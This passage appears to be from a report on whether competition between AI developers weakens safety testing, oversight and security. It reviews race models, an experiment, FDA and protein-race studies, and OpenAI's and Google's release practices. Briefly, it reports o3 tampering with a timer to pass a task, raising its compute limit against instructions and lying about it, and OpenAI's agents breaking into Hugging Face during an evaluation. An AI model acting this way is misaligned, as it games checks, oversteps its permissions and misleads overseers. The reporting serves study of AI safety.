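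*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a model much like the allocation model above. Firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety reduces the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and an AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

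They also find that firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. The critical number is a feature of the model and not an estimate for today's industry.

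The effect of additional resources also depends on the number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but above the critical number of firms it makes a catastrophe more likely. The large sums that AI developers have raised could therefore strengthen or weaken their safeguards, depending on how many developers are competing.

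### Separating the race from other reasons to hurry

A developer might neglect safety because it fears its rivals or because other people would suffer much of the harm. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. In the model, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint profits.

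Gan works out how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. With N labs, the minimum is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly rate at which labs discount future profits, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The Nr part is larger than r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own research adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The rest comes from the contest for the prize.

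With Gan's figures, r is 0.25% and N is 3, so the first part is 0.75%. The contest adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas labs under the common rule would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025.

The contest is race pressure. The hazard externality is closer to the ordinary temptation to skimp on safety when others bear the harm, although Gan counts only harm to other labs, not to the public. The share of the additional catastrophe risk that each explains depends on which one Gan removes first and on how dangerous full-speed development is.

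| Share of the additional risk that Gan attributes to the contest | If catastrophe is 75% likely at full speed | If catastrophe is 25% likely at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates reacts more strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize. In the less dangerous case, competition accounts for less than half of the additional risk on average, so it need not be the main reason for haste, even in a model built around a race.

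The figures also depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, which largely guarantees that the contest accounts for most of the 8.3%. The results are best read as showing how the two causes interact.

Gan fixes the share of computing power for safety at 5%, so the main model cannot show whether racing lowers that share. In a variation, Gan required every lab to devote 25% to safety. This rule protected safety work but did not reduce competitive pressure elsewhere. The labs raised research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%. It would have fallen to about 4% if a common rule had also limited the labs' speed.

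Researchers disagree about how rivals react when one developer becomes more cautious. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors conclude that if one firm credibly commits to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond less. If one of the three labs cuts its research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, which achieves 27% of the risk reduction from a common rule. If the prize were smaller, rivals would speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

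### Models in which competitors hold back

Competition can also make developers wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci consider two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. Tests may miss a danger, but a release reveals it, and the firm can then withdraw the product. The two products tend to have the same faults because the firms build them in similar ways. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its product proves safe.

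Suppose tests catch every danger, each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, a safe release earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs the firm 10. An untested release has an expected value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so two firms acting together would test first. A firm acting alone also considers market share. If the first mover keeps 70% of the market when both products are safe, and the chance that both are safe is about 0.86, going first is worth roughly 0.2 × 0.86, or 0.17. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.1, so both firms release untested products.

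If the first mover keeps only 60%, going first is worth about 0.09, and a firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait. But if it expects the rival to release early, it will release early too, because the two would split the early market and each would expect to lose only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". Both firms would be better off if they both waited, and they would wait if each trusted the other to.

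When tests are poor and the products are very similar, competition can instead give each firm a reason to let the other go first, because it can learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. As the probability of danger rises, the firms go from a race to the bottom to waiting too long, and eventually neither releases early. The analysis assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product without further harm, which isn't true of an AI model once its weights have been available for anyone to download.

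*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that danger can restrain competitors. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from pausing to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when that risk is low and hold back when it is high, with the leader pausing until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

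Faster progress in safety research and greater patience favour restraint. Secrecy about unreleased systems makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. In the model, firms know how large the risk is, but real executives disagree about it, and one who underestimates it could keep racing when the actual risk would justify a pause.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes a more ordinary case for competition. One provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The businesses bear the cost when the chatbot insults a customer or gives bad legal advice. Competition generally leads them to invest more in preventing such accidents than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers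 from the others. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full value of a safer model.

Tsoy's main model has only one provider, the closest equivalent to a frontier developer, so it does not cover a race between developers. It also excludes catastrophic risks. Competition could plausibly improve the safety features that customers notice while weakening less visible protections against rare disasters.

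Most of these models treat safety as a single quantity or leave it outside the firms' control. Armstrong and colleagues represent it as a number between 0 and 1, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as one pool of spending. Gan holds the amount of safety fixed, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research progresses regardless of what firms do. Choi and colleagues come closest to modelling a particular safeguard, the time allowed for tests before release. If total safety effort falls by a quarter, a developer may have reduced all four safeguards or abandoned one and kept three. The models therefore give reason to expect that racing lowers safety effort under certain conditions, but they cannot show whether the safeguards weaken together.

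### An experiment with paired players

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired participants and asked each to act for a company in a technology race.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

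A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds in a group with a 60% maximum faced a 30% risk.

The maximum strongly affects what a sensible pair would do. In an average-length game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 units each in the 90% group, 27 in the 60% group and 61 in the 10% group, so mutual Unsafe play was slightly better than mutual Safe play only in the 10% group.

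The data supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions. They expected less Unsafe play with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

Members of the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That rate differed from each of the other groups' by about a third of a standard deviation, a small-to-moderate effect that was just statistically significant. But the 10% group was added later, in a separate wave, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

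Fernández Domingos and Han found the clearest pattern in analyses they had not planned in advance. In their simpler statistical models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if an opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The association persisted in the more detailed models but was somewhat weaker. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later, although this was less certain.

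The headline finding is that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, which would fit a race in which players who are behind sacrifice safety to catch up. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed model, each additional step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the first-round choice was left out (p = 0.113).

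In the two simpler models that included race position, by contrast, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though the estimate was not significant at the 5% level. The detailed model's coefficients also imply that, among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being further ahead went with more Unsafe play. These results are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe choices move a player forward, so the players in front are often there because they took risks.

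The larger limitation is that the experiment varied the danger but put every player in the same kind of race, so it cannot show whether racing makes people less careful than they would be without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and they also warn that the associations between one round and the next do not prove causation. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm people outside the company. Players chose only between Safe and Unsafe, so the experiment also cannot show whether they would have cut one precaution while keeping another.

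The response to opponents still matters for AI. If developers react to what they think their rivals are doing, news that one of them has shortened its tests could lead others to shorten theirs. Several companies would then weaken the same safeguard one after another, which is not co-movement.

### Deadlines for drugs and races for protein structures

Some studies measure real organisations, which the models and the experiment do not. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law under which drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the agency commits to reviewing most new drugs by set deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines.

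They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that the manufacturer later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline group. The odds that it later received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious warning, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very imprecise because such events are rare, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

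FDA staff challenged the study in the same journal, writing that the data contained errors and that their own analysis of the agency's records found no statistically significant link. Carpenter's team maintained that the pattern held after corrections. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a fuller analysis that Carpenter published with different co-authors in 2012, again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those drugs later had more safety problems, including withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

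Some doubt remains about cause. A drug with ambiguous trial results probably takes longer to review, so the drugs still awaiting a decision near the deadline may have been riskier from the start. The studies also concern a deadline rather than a race, because the FDA had no rival agency to beat. They support the narrower point that reviewers may miss more when they have to decide by a fixed date, even if nobody has lowered the formal standard for approval. A launch date set to beat a competitor could affect an AI developer's testers in the same way.

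The 2012 study also drew on records from the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts that discuss difficult cases. Using these records, Carpenter and his co-authors suggested that deadlines may interfere with deliberation late in a review. If so, the same shortage of time weakened two safeguards, the testing and the discussion of its results. They presented this as a possible explanation for the safety problems and did not track evaluation and deliberation separately.

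Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied an actual race in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records objective measures of each structure's accuracy. Hill and Stein estimated how much attention each structure would attract, using information available before the project began. They found that proteins whose structures were expected to attract more attention drew more competing teams, and that scientists finished those structures faster and less accurately.

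Important proteins might be harder to work on, which would lower accuracy without any race. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at researchers in structural genomics groups, large projects whose scientists were under less pressure to publish first. Among these researchers, the link between a protein's promise and a rushed, less accurate structure was weaker. This comparison makes competition a more convincing cause here than in the drug study, where every reviewer faced deadlines.

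The closest equivalent in AI is the time a developer spends checking a model before release. Hill and Stein's results support the prediction that developers spend less time on this when being first matters more, and that the work suffers as a result. The results have no bearing on security, release thresholds or oversight staff.

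## OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. On 16 April 2025 it launched o3, which works through a problem at length before answering. People inside the company complained about hurried testing before both launches, and each time at least one other safeguard changed within days. Comparing the launches can therefore help show whether one company's safeguards weaken together. Much of the evidence comes from people who had fallen out with management, and OpenAI disputed parts of it.

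### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week. Three people who spoke anonymously said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

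A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete them, although he called the timing "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

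Both sides agree that the testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Even the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. Under the fallback plan, though, a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but not the launch date. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that studies the results and advises management, that it would have little time for this work. A single launch date therefore left less time both for the tests and for the people who might have objected to the results, which makes it what engineers call a coupling factor.

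The Post's anonymous sources blamed the launch date and did not mention a rival. In September 2024, anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the day after the launch. They also said that the testers had nine days, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, the safety report that usually accompanies a release, rated the model's persuasion risk as "medium", a level at which the framework permitted release.

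That card came out in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for catastrophic risks, also produced an outside assessment of GPT-4o, which *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates to 7 August. People outside the company could not judge the hurried tests until the public had been using the model for months.

### The end of the Superalignment team

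OpenAI had created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's two leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company.

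Leike explained his departure in a series of public posts on 17 May 2024. In the first, which Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reproduces, he announced that the previous day had been his last. In the posts that followed, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had been struggling to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparedness, as well as into his own field. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

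Leike's complaint is unusually good evidence because he was a senior manager who criticized the handling of several safeguards under his own name. But he blamed products and did not name a competitor, so his account fits ordinary commercial pressure as well as a race. Sutskever's departure had another plausible cause. He had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, quickly changed his mind, and stayed away from the company after Altman's return.

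Four days after Leike's posts, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received the promised share. About half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work said that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that its total budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the report. The promise covered four years, so a slow start did not strictly break it, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, before it could make up the shortfall.

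The refusals fit the model of a developer dividing a fixed number of staff-weeks, since the same chips can train the next product. They would also fit a company that had lost interest in the research. The Superalignment team mostly did research on future systems and did not review launches. When it ended, OpenAI lost some senior people who could object, but the tests and approvals for GPT-4o did not depend on the team.

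Fortune (2024) listed eight further departures in August, including another co-founder, John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had left. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost oversight staff, but competition for researchers had also given them somewhere to continue the work, which makes it harder to claim that rivalry weakens safeguards across the whole industry.

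### A security complaint from the year before

The reports about OpenAI's security came out in the same months but concerned 2023. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. On a podcast that June, he said he had written an internal memo the previous year calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important technical secrets. He said the company reprimanded him for later sharing the memo with board members. He believed the memo had contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to it.

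In July 2024 The New York Times reported, citing two anonymous people, that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had dealt with the incident before Aschenbrenner joined. He had said that a "major security incident" occurred a few weeks after he wrote his memo, so he may have meant a different one.

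Neither story is evidence that security weakened around the launch of GPT-4o. Aschenbrenner described a level of protection he considered too low, and a break-in in early 2023 cannot have resulted from a 2024 launch. His dispute with the company was about foreign spies, and neither side claimed that OpenAI had neglected security to beat Google. At most, the two reports suggest that one safeguard was already weak while two others were weakening. Weak security would add to the risk of a joint failure in May 2024, but it is not evidence of co-movement.

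### Days to test o3

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its own testers and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, gives its sources as eight people familiar with the matter, who said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Testing for GPT-4 had lasted six months.

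The Financial Times (2023) described a "red team" that spent six months trying to break GPT-4. One of its members, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and to find a place to make it. OpenAI prevented such answers before the wider release. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one person told the Financial Times in 2025 that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. A test of a few days could have missed them, although testers now know better where to look.

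Two complaints concerned which models OpenAI tested. It sometimes tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is finished. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a former technical employee's view that this is bad practice because people eventually use a different model. OpenAI had also committed to fine-tuning some models for dangerous tasks, such as those involved in making a biological weapon, to find out how much harm a determined user could do with them, but it had done so only with older, less capable models.

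OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that no common standard required fine-tuning. It also said automated tests had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The claim about automation is partly reasonable. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a team can reuse its questions on the next model. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which appeared four days after the Financial Times report, describes the automated tests as measuring "proxies" for dangerous capabilities. It also provides for "deep dives", such as red-teaming by human experts and laboratory studies, partly to check that the automated tests are right. It gives no figures for how many dangers each method catches, so outsiders cannot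 tell whether a few days of automated testing now catch as many as a few months of testing did in 2023.

The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates how much changed between the launches of GPT-4o and o3. Most of the fall from six months of testing came before May 2024, by which time OpenAI had already cut it to about a week. GPT-4's red team also started work before ChatGPT was released and its success set off the present race. And o3 followed a similar model, o1, that OpenAI had tested only months earlier, whereas GPT-4 was a bigger departure from earlier models.

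The Financial Times report addresses the cause more directly than most of the 2024 evidence. Its sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. But a tester quoted by Windows Central gave a slightly different reason, that OpenAI wanted the technology out faster "because there is more demand for it", and demand could hurry even a company without rivals. Kokotajlo told the Financial Times on the record that the companies were "all in a rush", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. However, he had left OpenAI a year earlier, so he could not have seen the testing of o3 himself.

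### What outside testers had

The system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model launched with it, gives more exact information about outside testers. OpenAI (2025) reports that METR worked on earlier checkpoints of both models for 15 days, with some of OpenAI's own test results to help it interpret its findings. On its blog, METR called the evaluation preliminary. It wrote in its report that it had done the work in a relatively short time, had tested o3 only with simple supporting software, and expected that more effort would bring out better performance.

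Fifteen days is longer than the "just days" in the newspaper report, and about twice what METR had for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when it received an earlier checkpoint a week before release. It can still be too short to show that a model is below a release threshold, which requires establishing an upper limit on the model's abilities. When METR tested early versions of o1 in 2024, it could not confidently establish such a limit in the time it had, because many of the models' failures looked fixable.

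During the 15 days, METR found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of its attempts, which researchers call reward hacking. One task was to make a piece of software run faster, and in five of 24 attempts o3 succeeded in tampering with the timer instead. METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a fully trained model, and that testing during development might be important.

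OpenAI also gave access to other outsiders. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 schemed less than o1 but still misled people. In one exercise, the model had a limit of 100 units of computing credit and an instruction not to change it. It raised the limit to 500 and then lied to an administrator about it. The American government's AI Safety Institute tested for cyber and biological abilities. Its British counterpart also tested for these, as well as for chemical dangers and autonomy, and it tested an early version of the protections against misuse. OpenAI says outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final candidate models, but it also says METR's results came from earlier checkpoints, which gives the complaint about checkpoints some documentary support.

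### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

On 14 April 2025, two days before releasing o3, OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models without a system card. It claimed that they beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, told TechCrunch that there was no system card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025).

The new framework supports her reasoning. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but smaller updates only if their abilities have grown unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A developer with such a rule can release models more often without publishing more reports, as long as it does not call each one a frontier model. The missing card reduced what outsiders could check, but it is not evidence that OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 any less, and nobody in these reports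 claimed that OpenAI left out the card because of a rival's launch.

### The clause on rivals

The revised framework is dated 15 April 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and the day before it released o3. The framework sets two danger levels in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" level introduces a new kind of danger. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

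A clause headed "Marginal risk" applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own requirements in that field, but only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment; and
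- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post announcing the revision, gives a shorter version of the clause, in which the trigger is only that a rival "releases" such a system.

A reasonable argument supports the clause. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that helps novices make a weapon, with no protections, anyone who wants that help can get it. OpenAI's own restrictions then prevent little harm while still frustrating legitimate scientists. The clause also allows changes only when a rival's protections are poor, so a faster rival with good protections would not trigger it.

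But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold, and the most important one is hard to judge because a dangerous model that few people use adds less risk than the same abilities in ChatGPT. Staying "more protective" than the least careful developer is a weak promise if that developer has almost no protections. If every company adopted the same rule, one careless firm could allow all the others to lower their standards. OpenAI saw this danger and writes that it included the third condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

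A less noticed passage lets rivals' models influence decisions even when the three conditions are not met. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's protections are good enough, it must consider, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce that the group has done so. Neither passage affected o3, because the group found that the model did not reach the High level in any field.

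The revision weakened some other requirements too. The first version required tests during training whenever a model's effective computing power had more than doubled. The second requires them before release, and during development only if OpenAI's forecasts justify it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also dropped its requirement to test fine-tuned models and had not listed this among its changes. The new text mentions fine-tuning as something to do if OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights. Dropping the requirement brought the written rule closer to the practice that people had complained about to the Financial Times a few days earlier.

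OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a risk that could hold back a release, saying that it did not meet the new definition of severe harm. According to the Journal's sources, GPT-4o had exceeded the limit for persuasion. OpenAI said it would address the problem through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse.

### Who decides

Under the framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final release decisions and accepts any remaining risk. The same person provides the resources for the safety work and appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group can recommend a delay but cannot impose one, and management may decide without it. In the framework's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, but the power to reverse it belongs to the board.

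Management also made the final decision under the first version, so this was not a weakening. But it means that evaluation, thresholds and the internal review panel lacked separate governance in both periods. If race pressure changed the chief executive's mind about a launch date, it could affect all three through him, and only the board could overrule him.

### Safeguards that grew stronger

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee the same month it launched GPT-4o. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that Altman would lead it, weeks after dismantling the old safety team. His leadership would have given the committee little independence. But in September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist and outside director, became its chair. OpenAI said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay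 a launch until safety concerns were met.

Employees also gained some formal rights after the protests of 2024, when current and former staff signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements. Under the 2025 framework, any employee can report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. These rights gave the remaining staff better ways to object, but many of OpenAI's most experienced objectors had left by April 2025.

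Security seems to have improved most clearly. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined the board and its safety committee in June 2024. The 2025 framework requires security controls for any High model, including strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. The requirement doesn't prove that OpenAI complied, but in July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had restricted access to its secrets and tightened physical security. It had reportedly sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, which OpenAI suspected had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Here competition apparently strengthened a safeguard, as the allocation model predicts for security against theft. The isolation of test environments, a separate safeguard, failed when OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging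 Face in July 2026.

The revised framework also requires OpenAI to write a report on the protections for each model that reaches the High threshold, as well as on its dangers. In July 2025, within three months of the revision, the framework led OpenAI to treat a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology as a precaution and release it with additional protections.

### How far the sources support a common cause

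The evidence varies a good deal in kind, and only some of it connects a change to competitors.

| Date | Safeguard | Reported weakness or change | Kind of source | Competition given as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Security | Intrusion, and a memo calling security insufficient | Anonymous people for the intrusion, a named former employee for the memo | No |
| July 2023 to May 2024 | Oversight staff | Far less computing power than promised | Anonymous people, partly supported by Leike | No |
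| May 2024 | Evaluation | About a week to test GPT-4o | Anonymous people; OpenAI confirms the week | Yes, by the Journal's sources |
| May 2024 | Oversight staff | Leaders resign and the Superalignment team ends | A named person, Leike | No, he blamed products |
| April 2025 | Evaluation | Days to test new models | Mostly anonymous people | Yes |
| April 2025 | Evaluation | Outside tests of o3 on earlier checkpoints | Documents | No |
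| 14 April 2025 | Evaluation | No system card for GPT-4.1 | A named spokesperson | No |
| 15 April 2025 | Release thresholds | Requirements may change if a rival lacks safeguards | A document | It makes a rival's conduct the condition |

OpenAI's evaluations and oversight staffing both weakened in May 2024. In April 2025, its evaluations and thresholds weakened while its security improved. The four safeguards did not all move in the same direction in either period. This pattern fits changing race pressure, which usually weakens some safeguards and spares others during an intense period, better than it fits a single cause that weakens all of them at once.

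The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Journalists ask about safety when a company is about to launch a product, and unhappy employees are more willing to talk then, so reports of weak safeguards would cluster around launches even if the safeguards were equally weak all year. The dates of the framework and of Leike's resignation don't depend on reporters, but by his own account he had been disagreeing with management for much longer than a week.

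The evidence that competition shortened the tests is fairly good, since insiders told two newspapers that it had, about two different launches. The evidence that competition caused the loss of staff is much weaker. The framework explicitly mentions rivals, but only in permitting a future change, and OpenAI had not used that permission when it launched o3.

### OpenAI's testing since o3

Outside testing became more thorough with GPT-5 in August 2025. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July, four weeks before the release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called this evaluation a big step forward. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming in the tests, and OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results could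 be misleading. Both checks depend on more than the number of days available, so the length of a test is an imperfect measure of its strength.

Testing time did not keep growing. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, took two weeks in November 2025. In April 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days. The two organisations ran different tests, so the figures do not show a trend, but OpenAI was still using short tests on unfinished models a year after people had complained about them.

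OpenAI's standard checks before release now also cover users who show signs of psychosis or mania, or who become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, according to a supplement to its GPT-5.1 system card. OpenAI has also continued to publish system cards, including the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for voice models on 8 July 2026. Days later, the Hugging Face break-in happened during one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations, and the company then paused some of its training. Until then, critics of its testing had complained that it ended too soon, and few people had asked whether the tests were safe to run.

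## Google, xAI and Anthropic in the same race, 2025 to early 2026

OpenAI's record alone cannot show whether the race or something particular to the company weakened its safeguards. Google, xAI and Anthropic competed with OpenAI over the same period, under very different managers and owners. If racing weakens safeguards, theirs should have weakened at about the same time too.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

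Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, which OpenAI calls a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. It did not mention outside testers. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April without naming them. Google published a longer report in late June. A Google DeepMind spokesperson later told TIME that the testers had included Apollo Research, and that Google had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

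Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to say it had gone back on its commitments, and that it would publish a more detailed report when the final version was fully available. It had labelled the March version experimental. PauseAI treated the model as released from the day the public could use it, and described the April version as essentially the same as the March version.

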